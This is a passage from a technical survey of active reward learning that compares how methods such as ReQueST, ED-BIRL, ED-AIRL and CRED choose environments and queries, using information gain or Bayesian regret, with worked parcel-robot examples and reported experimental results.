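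In a navigation task, the agent trained in a corner near the goal and then started in the opposite corner, close to a trap. Methods limited to queries about behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST, which could use queries about any point on the map, learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a sanity check that only methods with unrestricted queries could pass, so it demonstrates the principle but provides little evidence of how large the benefit is elsewhere.

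Results were more mixed in a car-racing game with images as states. Optimising the starting image produced questions that nobody could interpret, even with a high λ, so Reddy and colleagues took starting states from real training data instead. Questions restricted to feasible driving then worked best. The most valuable score in this game was low predicted reward, rather than disagreement. Performance fell most when they dropped the trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which included examples of leaving the road that are rare in ordinary driving.

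ReQueST still beat the methods that learned from actual driving. But when Reddy and colleagues tested navigation in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than those methods and sometimes did worse. Questions about unusual behaviour help if the robot will later encounter unusual situations. Simulated users supplied all the labels, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge such scenes.

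### Proposing the next environment to a reward designer

Engineers usually write a reward function that works in a few test environments, revise it when they find an environment where it produces bad behavior, and repeat the process. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, proposed turning this trial and error into a series of queries in which the designer compares reward functions. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let the system choose the test environments. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments seen so far. The system treats it as evidence about what the designer wants, then proposes the environment where the next revision should be most informative.

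He and Dragan call the written reward a proxy, w̃, and distinguish it from the true weights w*. Let ξ(w̃, Mᵢ) be the best trajectory in environment Mᵢ according to the proxy. Their observation model, which they took from earlier research on inverse reward design, is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β Σ R*(ξ(w̃, Mᵢ))),

where R* is the reward under the true weights, the sum runs over the environments that the designer considered, and β measures how reliably the designer finds a good proxy. A designer is more likely to write a proxy if it produces behaviour that they truly like. The proxy's individual numbers matter only through that behaviour.

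Suppose the parcel robot's designer can write only (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and β is 1. In the paved town, both proxies send the robot along the short route, so the designer's choice reveals nothing. With 4 metres of grass on the short route, (−1, 0) sends the robot across the grass and (−1, −1) sends it around the grass. A designer who dislikes grass would lose 2 points with the wrong proxy, and so writes the right one 88% of the time. The proxy reveals 0.47 bits, the same as a comparison of the two routes. In a richer environment, where different proxies can produce many different trajectories, a single proxy can reveal more than 1 bit.

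Ideally, the system would propose the environments that lead to the highest true reward after deployment, but it cannot compute these because it knows neither w* nor where the robot will work. He and Dragan therefore aim to identify w*, reasoning that a robot that knows the true weights has no regret in any environment. They score each candidate environment by mutual information (also called information gain), treating the designer's next proxy as the answer. To reduce computation, they assume that this proxy will equal the true weights instead of drawing it from the observation model.

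A particle filter tracks the belief as a few hundred weight vectors, called particles. When a new proxy arrives, the filter scores each particle by how well it explains the proxy. It then draws a new set from these particles with probabilities proportional to their scores, so high-scoring particles tend to be duplicated and low-scoring ones dropped. The observation formula also needs a normalising constant that covers every proxy the designer could have written, which He and Dragan approximate by sampling.

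They test two modes. In joint mode, the designer writes a reward that suits all the environments so far. In independent mode, the reward only has to suit the newest environment, a task that earlier research had found easier for designers. The belief update in joint mode treats each proxy reward as new evidence about every environment so far, so after five proposals the first environment has been counted at least five times. A designer who edits the previous reward instead of starting afresh hasn't provided that much evidence, so the belief can become too confident.

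The experiments use a car that must merge into the leftmost of three lanes. Its reward weighs six features: speed, control effort, distance from the target lane, closeness to other vehicles, closeness to obstacles, and leaving the road. The environment parameters are the starting positions of two other vehicles and two traffic cones, which allow about 274,000 development environments. The system draws 64 of these at random and proposes the most informative. With 500 particles, each proposal requires solving 32,000 planning problems and takes about four minutes. Because the proposed environment is only the best of a small sample, He and Dragan suggest optimising the parameters directly as an improvement.

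He and Dragan compared this method with two baselines, which proposed either random environments or the most difficult ones. They defined difficulty as the sum of the inverse distances to the other vehicles and cones, so crowded scenes counted as difficult. Simulated designers worked through nine rounds from each of six random starting environments. He and Dragan then measured regret in 500 deployment environments, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible reward in each. Mutual information led to lower regret than both baselines in both modes (p < 0.05). It also led to lower regret than the designer's latest proxy alone. The simulated designers were much noisier than the observation model assumed (their β was at most 0.1, while the model assumed 1), so the method tolerated at least this much error in its model of the designer.

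The current estimate often failed in the proposed environments, even though the criterion does not select for failures. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, a scene the difficulty score would not have selected. The difficulty baseline kept proposing similar crowded scenes that earlier revisions had already handled.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then acted as the designer. After ten minutes to learn the features, they wrote rewards over four rounds, with three methods and three random seeds, for a total of 36 designs. The true weights were unknown this time, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards written with the mutual-information proposals caused the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments. The experts also rated the driving in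 each proposed environment on seven-point scales. By these ratings, the mutual-information environments were edge cases more often than the difficult ones. In some of the highest-rated cases, the car broke none of the seven rules because it narrowly avoided a collision.

The expert study is weaker evidence than the simulations because it has only 36 designs and no reported significance test. Both support choosing whole environments for the information they are expected to provide. But writing a reward function is slow and takes a specialist, and neither experiment tests whether choosing environments this way would help someone who only picks the better of two trajectories.

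### When the criterion picks the wrong environment

In language-model training, the prompt serves as the environment, because people usually compare two responses to the same prompt. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) showed that collecting comparisons on random prompts can leave a fixed gap between the model and the best policy. With its method for choosing prompts, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. *ActiveDPO* (2025) chooses the prompt and the two responses together, favouring those whose estimated reward is most uncertain. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random sampling when it chose prompts by entropy and then filtered the response pairs by predicted reward difference. It tested only this strategy, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, in online direct preference optimisation,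 which trains a model on comparisons of its own fresh responses. The paper attributes the result to the wide variety already present in these responses and to the models' strong prior knowledge. A robot confined to a paved town has no such variety, so the result is mainly a reason to expect little from choosing environments where random ones already differ in the ways that matter.

Even when environments differ, the most informative one can teach the robot something it will never use. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues call information gain about the parameters flawed for this reason.

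For example, suppose the robot knows that the operator's weight on length is −1. The weight on grass may be 0 or −1 and the weight on cobblestones 0 or −2, with all combinations equally likely. The simulator can cover the 4-metre route with either surface, while the 6-metre route stays paved. The grass question yields an expected 0.47 bits and the cobblestone question 0.71, because the operator's choice is more predictable if the weight is −2 than if it is −1. The criterion therefore selects cobblestones, even if the towns the robot will serve have none. With a dozen such surfaces, laid one at a time, the robot would ask about all twelve before asking about grass.

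A learner could instead count only information about which route the robot should take in the towns it will serve. The cobblestone question would then be worthless. But the learner would need some idea of where the robot will work, and He and Dragan assumed that the system does not have this.

Under this criterion, the robot also plans only one step ahead. This may sacrifice little information if the robot can change towns after every question. Given the operator's weights, each answer is independent of the others, so the answers to a list of questions fixed in advance never reveal more together than the sum of what each would reveal alone. The robot therefore can't miss a pair of towns that are uninformative separately but informative together. However, it may pass over a question that reveals little itself but whose answer would show which town to build next, and He and Dragan acknowledge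 that planning several rounds ahead could improve their proposals.

Looking only one question ahead is a bigger mistake when the robot stays in a town for several questions, perhaps because each new environment takes minutes to compute. Suppose one town has cobblestones and another has grass on one short cut and gravel on a second, with the robot as unsure about gravel as about grass. The best single question is expected to yield 0.71 bits in the first town and 0.47 in the second, so a robot looking one question ahead picks the first. But it has only 1 bit to learn about cobblestones, however many questions it asks. Four questions in the second town, two about each surface, would yield about 1.4 bits. A robot that plans to ask four questions should rank the towns by the information it expects from all four.

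## Choosing the environment where the current reward estimate does worst

Information gain includes everything the robot could learn about the operator, even things that would never change its route. The main alternative is to score an environment by how much reward the robot would lose there if it acted on its present belief. In the two-route example, the expected loss is 1 point in the town with 4 metres of grass and zero in the town with 2 metres, where the short route is never worse. A learner using this criterion would therefore build the town with 4 metres.

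The expected loss is called Bayesian regret. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) used it to choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. Earlier researchers had studied how to learn a reward by changing someone's circumstances and watching the response.

### Incentives that reveal a reward

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) imagines parents who want their child to come home after school instead of going to the park. The parents can offer snack money or television time, but they don't know how much the child likes the park. Zhang and Parkes rejected direct questions as intrusive and hard to answer accurately, so the parents learn about the child's reward function from how the child responds to incentives.

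The same year, Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, treated a simpler version in which the interested party wants one particular policy. The procedure is:

1. Observe the agent's current policy and write down the inequalities that any reward explaining it must satisfy.
2. Guess a reward that satisfies them. Find an affordable incentive that would make the desired policy best under this guess, by a margin of at least ε.
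3. Offer the incentive and observe the new policy.
4. Stop if the agent follows the desired policy. Otherwise, add the inequalities implied by the new policy and guess again.

The procedure stops as soon as an incentive works, even if that incentive was based on a wrong guess about the reward. It learns only as much about the reward as the goal requires, and regret is appealing for the same reason.

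Each failure rules out the guess and a small cube of similar rewards around it. The margin ε guarantees this, because under any reward in the cube the agent would have followed the desired policy. Only finitely many such cubes fit into a bounded space, so the process must end. It ends much sooner if the interested party always guesses the centroid, the centre of mass of the remaining rewards. Each failure then removes at least 1/e of the remaining volume, about 37%, and the number of rounds is at most

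|S| log_b (R_max / δ), with b = 1 / (1 − 1/e) and δ = ε(1 − γ) / 2γ,

where |S| is the number of states, R_max is the largest reward the agent could have, and δ is the side length of a cube. With nine states, R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 102 rounds. The corresponding number of cubes is about 2 × 10²⁰.

Computing the centroid exactly is intractable, but the average of randomly sampled rewards is close enough with high probability. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions for this logarithmic convergence and extends the method to cases where the interested party sees only part of the agent's behaviour. In practice, simpler rules needed few rounds, and the best one averaged fewer than seven in the simulated walk home, on maps of up to 16 states.

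A parcel robot's designer would change the streets rather than offer incentives, which change the reward. Zhang and Parkes argued that their proof of convergence still holds when the interested party changes the transition dynamics, as long as the states stay the same. Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, developed this into a framework that covers any change with predictable effects, such as placing obstacles in a robot's way. If there are finitely many candidates for the agent's preferences, every round either improves the best result so far or rules out at least one candidate.

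The basic methods assume that the agent doesn't anticipate future incentives, but a child who notices that going to the park leads to better snacks might keep going there. Zhang and colleagues also considered agents that do think ahead. If the interested party wants one particular decision and the agent prefers any change in the environment to none, a sufficiently patient agent will still eventually make that decision, because it doesn't want the interested party to stop making changes. In all this work, the interested party pursues its own goal, but the parcel robot is supposed to serve the operator, so we have to measure its losses by the operator's reward.

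### Learning from mistakes

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a robot that performs a series of tasks for the person it learns from. The reward in each task is the sum of a known part, such as a bonus for parking the car, and a hidden part that stays the same across tasks, such as the person's concern for pedestrians.

If the robot can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden part of the reward by binary search. Amin and colleagues constructed a task in which the person can either stay in the current state forever or move to a reference state worth zero. The robot adds a known bonus to staying. If the person stays, the hidden reward plus the bonus is at least zero; if they leave, it is at most zero. Each demonstration halves the range of possible hidden rewards in every state at once. If the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations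 determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. This requires demonstrations that reveal what the person would do from every state, and complete freedom to design tasks. A slightly longer proof gives a similar result when the robot can change only the environment and not the bonus.

Amin and colleagues also considered tasks that the robot does not choose. It proposes a policy for each, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than ε compared with the best one. The robot keeps an ellipsoid of possible reward weights and acts on the weights at its centre. When it makes a mistake, the demonstrated behaviour must be better under the true weights but no better under the weights at the centre. This rules out half of the ellipsoid. The robot fits the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half and continues. With d unknown weights, it makes at most

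2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. For two weights and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d log(1/ε) in the worst case.

Amin and colleagues proved that once no possible task could cause another mistake, every estimated reward weight is within ε of its true value. A robot that doesn't choose its tasks may wait indefinitely for the mistakes it needs to reach that accuracy. If it can choose its environments, it can look for those mistakes, but it doesn't know the true reward, so it has to predict where it is likely to make them.

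### The maximin objective

Kleine Buening and colleagues make this prediction with the learner's belief. In each round the learner picks an environment, an expert demonstrates the task there, and the learner updates its belief. The environments differ only in their transition dynamics T, so T also serves as the environment's name. If the true reward is R, a policy π loses

ℓ_R(T, π) = V*_{R,T} − V^π_{R,T},

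where V^π_{R,T} is the discounted reward that π earns on average and V*_{R,T} is the most that any policy could earn. The Bayesian regret of π is the average of this loss over the belief. The learner chooses the environment that achieves

max over T of min over π of E[ℓ_R(T, π)].

For each environment, the minimum selects the policy with the lowest expected loss under the robot's belief about the reward. The maximum then selects the environment where that loss is highest. Reversing the order would instead select the single policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss across all the environments.

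The minimum is easier to compute than it looks. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the least regret is the one that is optimal for R̄, the average reward under the belief. The objective for each environment becomes

E[V*_{R,T}] − V*_{R̄,T}.

In the town with 4 metres of grass, the best route under (−1, 0) scores −4 and the best under (−1, −1) scores −6, for an average of −5. Under the average weights, (−1, −0.5), both routes score −6, which is lower by the 1 point found above. Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of perfect information. It is the most reward the robot should give up to learn the operator's reward function before choosing a route.

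Choosing environments by regret, the gap between the best policy's score and the robot's, avoids impossible tasks without a separate test of whether the task is solvable. If walls surround the depot, every policy scores terribly, so a learner that looked only for low robot scores would favor that environment. But the best policy there does no better than the robot's, so the regret is zero. Regret is also zero in a town where all the routes are equally long and grassy. An expert's demonstration in either place would teach the robot little.

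Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that if the maximum regret is zero, planning for R̄ gives an optimal policy in every environment in the set. A loss can't be negative, so an average loss of zero means that the policy loses nothing under any reward the belief still allows. The guarantee holds only if the belief still allows the true reward, and it doesn't cover environments outside the set. The weights may also still be uncertain when the maximum regret is zero. For example, if the set contains only the paved town and the one with 2 metres of grass, the maximum regret is already zero, although the robot hasn't learned whether the operator minds grass.

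### Finding the environment

A set of possible environments can be enormous. In one of their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues used tasks with 50 states and 15 possible sets of transition probabilities for each state. These combine into about 6 × 10⁵⁸ environments. When the choices for different states are independent like this, the learner can search them with a version of value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates an estimate of how good each state is. At every state, the algorithm picks the transitions that maximise

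E[max over a of Σ T(s′|s, a) V_R(s′)] − max over b of Σ T(s′|s, b) V_R̄(s′).

The two sums give the value of the next state under a sampled reward R and under the average reward R̄. The algorithm then repeatedly updates the value estimates until they converge. Each pass evaluates 750 options instead of every combination, and the result approximates the environment with the highest regret.

If the environments have no such structure, or the learner can only run simulators of them, it has to try them one by one. In each simulator, it trains one policy for its best guess of the reward and another for every rival reward, then adds up how much worse the best-guess policy does than each of the others. To save time, the learner can test only a random sample of simulators.

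The computation still grows with the square of the number of rounds, because the version for large tasks adds a rival in every round. Choosing the second to fifth environments from samples of five requires training 70 policies to completion. The whole algorithm took between half a day and a day to run five rounds on one machine. This may be acceptable when each round involves a demonstration that is hard to collect, but someone answering a preference query in a few seconds won't wait hours for the next one.

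### Combining demonstrations from different environments

Once the expert has acted in several environments, the learner has to combine the observations. The Bayesian version, ED-BIRL, assumes that the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and c measures the expert's reliability. Q* depends on the environment but R does not, so the learner can multiply the probabilities of all the observed actions, calculating each with the Q* of the environment where the expert took it. The learner then samples rewards from the resulting belief and uses them to find the next environment, which is practical only for small tasks.

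For larger tasks, ED-AIRL uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This method trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a policy's, and trains the policy to imitate the expert well enough to fool the network. It then extracts a reward from the network. With several environments, each has its own policy and its own correction for expected future reward, but all share one reward function. That reward depends only on the state, because the same action may have different effects in different environments.

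ED-AIRL replaces the belief over reward functions with a list of reward estimates, each fitted to the demonstrations from a single environment. Its best guess is a separate estimate fitted to all the demonstrations. This weakens the link to the theory, because a true belief would lower the probability of an estimate that later demonstrations contradict, while ED-AIRL keeps weighting every estimate equally. An early estimate that treats grass as harmless would therefore keep leading the learner to choose grassy towns, even after the operator had repeatedly avoided the grass. The first choice of environment is even less reliable, because the best guess and the only estimate to compare it with are separate fits to the same demonstrations.

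### Mazes with three goals

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested ED-BIRL in a small maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The expert earned 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for touching lava, and discounting made nearer goals more attractive. The learner could add, move or remove obstacles but could not change the goals or the lava. It chose three mazes and saw two demonstrations in each.

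After three rounds, ED-BIRL had located all three goals and most of the lava. It blocked the way to goals it had already found, which forced the expert to reveal another. In a fixed maze, the expert kept walking to the nearest goal, so further demonstrations could never reveal the rest. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three goals, because some had obstacles that cut the expert off from every goal, and in others the expert went to the same goal again. In a second layout, even eight random mazes that left the expert room to move were not enough.

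These mazes are illustrations, not averages over many runs. The experiment with 50-state tasks provides broader evidence, but it covers only five randomly generated tasks. The learner saw one demonstration per round for ten rounds, and Kleine Buening and colleagues then tested its reward estimate in 500 environments with altered dynamics. ED-BIRL had a lower loss throughout than learners using randomly selected environments or a single environment. It even did slightly better than the single-environment learner in the environment where that learner had received all its demonstrations.

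### Robots with altered bodies and gravity

The larger experiments used a continuous maze and simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots included the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah, and Swimmer, which moves through fluid. Each task had 20 environments available for demonstrations and ten others for testing. The mazes differed in their walls, and the robot environments differed in gravity and in the robots' bodies.

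Each method received 50 demonstrations. ED-AIRL and its random counterpart spread them over ten environments in the maze and five in the other tasks, always starting with the unaltered environment. The single-environment method received all 50 in the unaltered environment. The researchers then trained a new policy on each learned reward in every test environment and scored it by the true reward. In the table below, 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is the expert's. The last column shows generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which copies the expert's behaviour without producing a reward that can be used in new environments.

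| Task | Designed environments | Random environments | Single environment | Imitation (GAIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 17 ± 1 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 34 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −6 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 110 ± 1 |

The ranges are standard errors, over five runs in the maze and ten in the other tasks. Designed environments scored at least 18 points higher than a single environment in every task. Much of this improvement comes from using several environments, regardless of how they were chosen. Random selection scored nominally higher than designed environments on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Designed environments beat random selection by 18 points in the maze and 16 on Swimmer, but neither difference is more than about one and a half times its standard error. The results therefore support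 learning from varied environments more strongly than they support choosing them by regret.

ED-AIRL may also have had too few environments to choose from to show its full benefit. Each round, it chose from a random sample of ten in the maze and only five in the robot tasks, so its choices were partly random too. In the maze, at least, it chose as the theory predicts, consistently avoiding environments that resembled the starting one and an environment where the expert couldn't move.

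In the maze, the expert always collected three targets in the same order, although the order made no difference to the true reward. The single-environment method learned a reward for following that order. If a wall blocked the first target, this reward penalised the robot for collecting the others. ED-AIRL's reward instead encouraged the robot to collect whatever targets it could reach.

On Swimmer, plain imitation beat every method that learned a reward. GAIL scored 110, and behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions, scored 130. The expert's movements apparently kept working when gravity or the body changed, so a policy could copy them without inferring their purpose. On a fifth task, the four-legged Ant, all three reward-learning methods did worse than a random policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning was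 already known to fail on the standard version of this task, and better environments did not prevent the failure here.

### Where regret and information disagree

Information gain can also rank environments for demonstrations. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes choosing each environment to maximise the expected information about the reward from the expert's next demonstration. This can lead to a different choice, as in the parcel robot example. Suppose the robot can build either of two towns, and the operator's weights are again (−1, 0) or (−1, −1) with equal probability.

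| Town | Short route (length, grass) | Long route (length, grass) | Information gain | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | (12, 6) | (18, 0) | 0.30 bits | 0 points |
| Small | (4, 2) | (5, 0) | 0.16 bits | 0.5 points |

In the large town, an operator who ignores grass prefers the short route by 6 points, and one who dislikes grass is indifferent. The operator's choice is informative, but the robot can safely take the short route without knowing the answer. In the small town, each route is 1 point better under one of the candidates. The robot might choose wrongly there, but a single answer often doesn't reveal a 1-point difference. Information gain therefore selects the large town, and regret selects the small one.

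If the robot will work in both towns, the large town is a slightly better place to ask. One answer there reduces the expected loss in the small town from 0.5 points to 0.25, whereas an answer in the small town reduces it to 0.27. The regret criterion does not account for this because it measures how much the robot could lose in an environment, not how much feedback from that environment would reduce its losses.

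Now suppose the surface in the large town is cobblestones, and the operator's weight on cobblestones is 0 or −1, independently of the weight on grass. Both towns keep the same scores. But an answer about cobblestones gives no information about grass, so asking in the large town leaves the expected loss at 0.5 points, and the town chosen by regret is the right one. To get both cases right, the robot would have to predict its belief after each possible answer and calculate the remaining regret across all the towns it will serve. This combines the strengths of the two criteria but requires much more planning.

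The criteria partly agree. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if a policy has a significant chance of high regret, a demonstration from at least one state has a guaranteed minimum of expected information. The policy's action in that state may be fine or clearly worse than another, and the expert's choice helps settle which. The large town example shows that the reverse does not hold, since a demonstration can be informative even where there is no regret.

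*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose dynamics for demonstrations. The learner also selects environments one at a time and queries an expert in each, and the reward is linear in unknown parameters.

### Replacing demonstrations with comparisons

The regret of an environment depends on the learner's belief about the reward and the possible policies, but not on the kind of feedback. A learner could therefore use the same objective to choose an environment for a preference query. It would also have to choose two trajectories to compare, since the expert would no longer be supplying a trajectory by demonstration.

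In a town with fixed routes, positive regret guarantees that there is a useful pair of routes to compare. At least one candidate must rank some other route above the robot's current choice. The current choice is at least as good on average, so another candidate must rank it above that route. Asking the operator to compare the two routes helps distinguish the candidates. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) used regret to choose the paths in a query. In simulations, its estimates converged faster than those of an entropy-based method, and its questions were easier to answer. The paper did not include a study with real users.

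A comparison can be informative even when the regret is zero. Suppose a town has a direct paved route of 2 metres and two detours, one with 4 metres of grass and the other with 6 metres of paving. Both candidates prefer the direct route, so the regret is zero. An operator asked for a demonstration would usually take that route, so the robot could expect to gain only about 0.05 bits from it. Comparing the two detours would provide 0.47 bits, as much as the best question in the earlier two-route example. A criterion that rejects this town makes sense for demonstrations, but it doesn't account for people's ability to judge routes they would never take, which is one advantage of comparisons.

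But a demonstration can reveal something the learner had not thought to ask about. When ED-BIRL blocked a known goal, the expert walked straight to one the learner did not know about. A learner using comparisons would itself have to propose a path to that goal. If the goal were equally likely to be in any of 32 squares, finding it would take at least five comparisons, because each provides at most 1 bit of information.

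Demonstrations are already harder to give than comparisons, and redesigning the environment also makes them harder. The experts in the control experiments were policies trained separately for each altered environment. A human expert would have to learn to control a robot with a different body or under different gravity before giving a useful demonstration.

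## Searching over environments and questions together

A learner that asks for comparisons has to choose an environment and two trajectories for every question. CRED, short for Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design, chooses all three by information gain. Tung and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and expanded it in 2026, when they described it as adapting Kleine Buening and colleagues' idea from demonstrations to comparisons. CRED looks for

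max over θ of max over (ξ_A, ξ_B) ∈ Ξ(θ) of F(ξ_A, ξ_B; θ),

where Ξ(θ) contains every pair of trajectories that is possible under θ, and F is the information gain from asking someone to compare the pair in that environment. Checking every pair in every environment would take far too long. CRED therefore has an inner search that proposes a good pair for a given environment, and an outer search that decides which environments to try.

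### Routes that suit rival preferences

The inner search has four steps:

1. Sample N weight vectors from the current belief.
2. Keep M of them whose directions differ as much as possible.
3. For each of the M vectors, find the trajectory that would be best if these were the person's true weights.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these trajectories, and return the best pair.

In the second step, CRED picks one vector at a time and compares directions by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The parcel robot's first two candidates, w₁ = (−0.6, −0.2) and w₂ = (−0.1, −0.9), have a cosine distance of 0.58. A third sample, (−0.3, −0.1), is half of w₁, so its distance from w₁ would be 0. It and w₁ rank all routes the same way, so planning a separate route for it would waste time.

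The third step can use any planner that suits the task. Tung and colleagues use value iteration to find the best route on a street map. For a simulated spacecraft they use PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy by trial and error, and for a robot arm they use CHOMP, which repeatedly adjusts a rough path to improve its score. They call the procedure counterfactual reasoning because it computes what the robot would do if a guess about the person were true.

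Trajectories found this way tend to make good questions. Suppose ξ₁ is the best trajectory under w₁ and ξ₂ is the best under w₂, and let ΔΦ = Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂). Then

w₁ · ΔΦ ≥ 0 and w₂ · ΔΦ ≤ 0,

since neither trajectory can beat the other under the weights for which the other is best. The choice model therefore gives ξ₁ at least a 50% chance under w₁ and at most a 50% chance under w₂. The answer helps to tell the two candidates apart unless both are indifferent. If A and B are the only routes to an address, the inner search will propose them, because w₁ favours A and w₂ favours B. It will never propose C and D, because both candidates prefer C. A pair that separates two candidates may still reveal little about the others, which is why CRED scores each pair against the belief as a whole.

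The inner search covers only a small part of Ξ(θ), though. In the earlier town with a direct paved route and two detours, the direct route is best under both candidates. The inner search would find the same trajectory twice and score the town zero, although comparing the detours would provide 0.47 bits. In practice, CRED gives an environment a positive score only if the sampled candidates have different best trajectories there. This makes it closer to the regret criterion than its formula suggests, but it can still ask about cobblestones that the robot will never encounter.

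### Predicting the score of untried environments

Each environment that the outer search tries requires a complete inner search, which returns a score but doesn't show which change to θ would raise it. CRED therefore uses Bayesian optimisation. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method as suited to functions that provide no derivatives and are so slow to evaluate that a few hundred evaluations are the limit. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses the model to pick the next θ to try, and refits the model with the new score.

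The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that similar environments have similar scores, and it gives every untried environment a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. Suppose that before any trials, the model expects a score of m with a standard deviation of s. If the robot then tries one environment and measures a score of y, the prediction for another environment becomes

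μ = m + ρ(y − m), with σ = s√(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the assumed correlation between the two scores. A close neighbour has a correlation near 1, so its prediction moves almost all the way to y and its uncertainty almost disappears. A distant environment keeps its original prediction. With several measurements, the formulas are

μ(θ) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m) and σ²(θ) = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k,

where y now lists all the measured scores, K contains the covariances between the environments already tried, and k contains the covariances between θ and each of them.

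CRED then tries the environment with the highest upper confidence bound,

UCB(θ) = μ(θ) + κσ(θ).

An environment can have a high bound because the model predicts a good score or because the prediction is uncertain. The constant κ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets.

For example, suppose the parcel robot can lay from 0 to 10 metres of grass in the two-route town, in whole metres. The grass covers the 4-metre route first, and whatever is left over goes on the 6-metre route. The candidates are again (−1, 0) and (−1, −1). The model starts with m = 0.2 bits and s = 0.2 bits, and towns that differ by d metres of grass have a correlation of exp(−d²/8). The robot has already tried 0, 3 and 8 metres, which scored 0, 0.30 and 0 bits. With κ = 2.576, the model gives these values for some of the other towns:

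| Metres of grass | Predicted score (bits) | Uncertainty (bits) | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.308 | 0.086 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.239 | 0.144 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.134 | 0.146 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.159 | 0.48 |

The town with 4 metres has the highest predicted score, but the model's prediction there is already fairly certain because the robot has tried 3 metres. The robot therefore tries 5 metres, where the inner search finds a question worth 0.30 bits. After refitting the model, it tries 10 metres, where both candidates choose the short route, so the score is zero. On the next round it tries 4 metres and finds the question worth 0.47 bits, the best in any of the 11 towns. The search took six trials, and the operator sees only the winning question.

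CRED uses a Python library called bayes_opt, whose default κ is 2.576, the value used in the example. Computing the bound takes no planning, so before choosing a single environment to try, the library by default checks the bound at 10,000 random settings and improves it by gradient steps from ten starting points. CRED's model uses a Matérn kernel, a correlation formula that allows rougher functions than the one in the example.

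### What the learner can change

The two papers apply CRED to five tasks.

| Task | Environment parameters (θ) | What they mainly change |
|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation (2025) | Terrain of each of 225 cells | Features |
| Street map (2025) | Distance, travel time and change in elevation for each of 12 streets | Features |
| Lunar Lander (2026) | Wind power, from 1 to 20 | Dynamics |
| Robot arm carrying coffee (2026) | Positions of seven kinds of object on a table | Features |
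| Street navigation (2026) | Surfaces of the streets on the shortest path | Features |

In the 2026 paper, Tung and colleagues define each θ as fixing the transition dynamics, but only the wind in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, clearly alters the physics, because the same thrust takes the lander somewhere else when the wind picks up. Resurfacing a street changes only the features, as with the grass in the two-route town. Moving a laptop to the other side of the table mainly changes how often a given path of the arm passes above it.

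The tasks also differ greatly in how much searching they require. Lunar Lander has a single setting, so trying each whole number from 1 to 20 would cover it reasonably well, and Bayesian optimisation mainly saves training runs. In the grid task, each of the 225 cells can be brick, gravel, sand or grass, which gives about 3 × 10¹³⁵ possible grids.

### Compressing an environment into a short vector

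A Gaussian process can easily fail with 225 settings, because distances between environments grow with the number of settings and correlations shrink with distance. If every setting runs from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random environments is 1/6 with one setting and 37.5 with 225. Under the correlation formula exp(−d²/2), the correlations at those distances are 0.92 and 0.000000007. Untried environments then look unrelated to the ones already tried, so the model has no basis for predicting their results. Frazier put the usual limit at about 20 settings.

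Tung and colleagues judged 225 grid cells too many to search over directly, so they compressed the grid with a variational autoencoder. One neural network, the encoder, turns an environment into a short vector z, and another, the decoder, turns z back into an environment. Training adjusts both networks until the decoder's output closely matches the original environment. It also adds random noise to z and keeps the vectors near zero, so that similar vectors decode to similar environments. The outer search can then vary z instead of the individual cells. For each vector it picks, it decodes the environment, runs the inner search there, and records the score.

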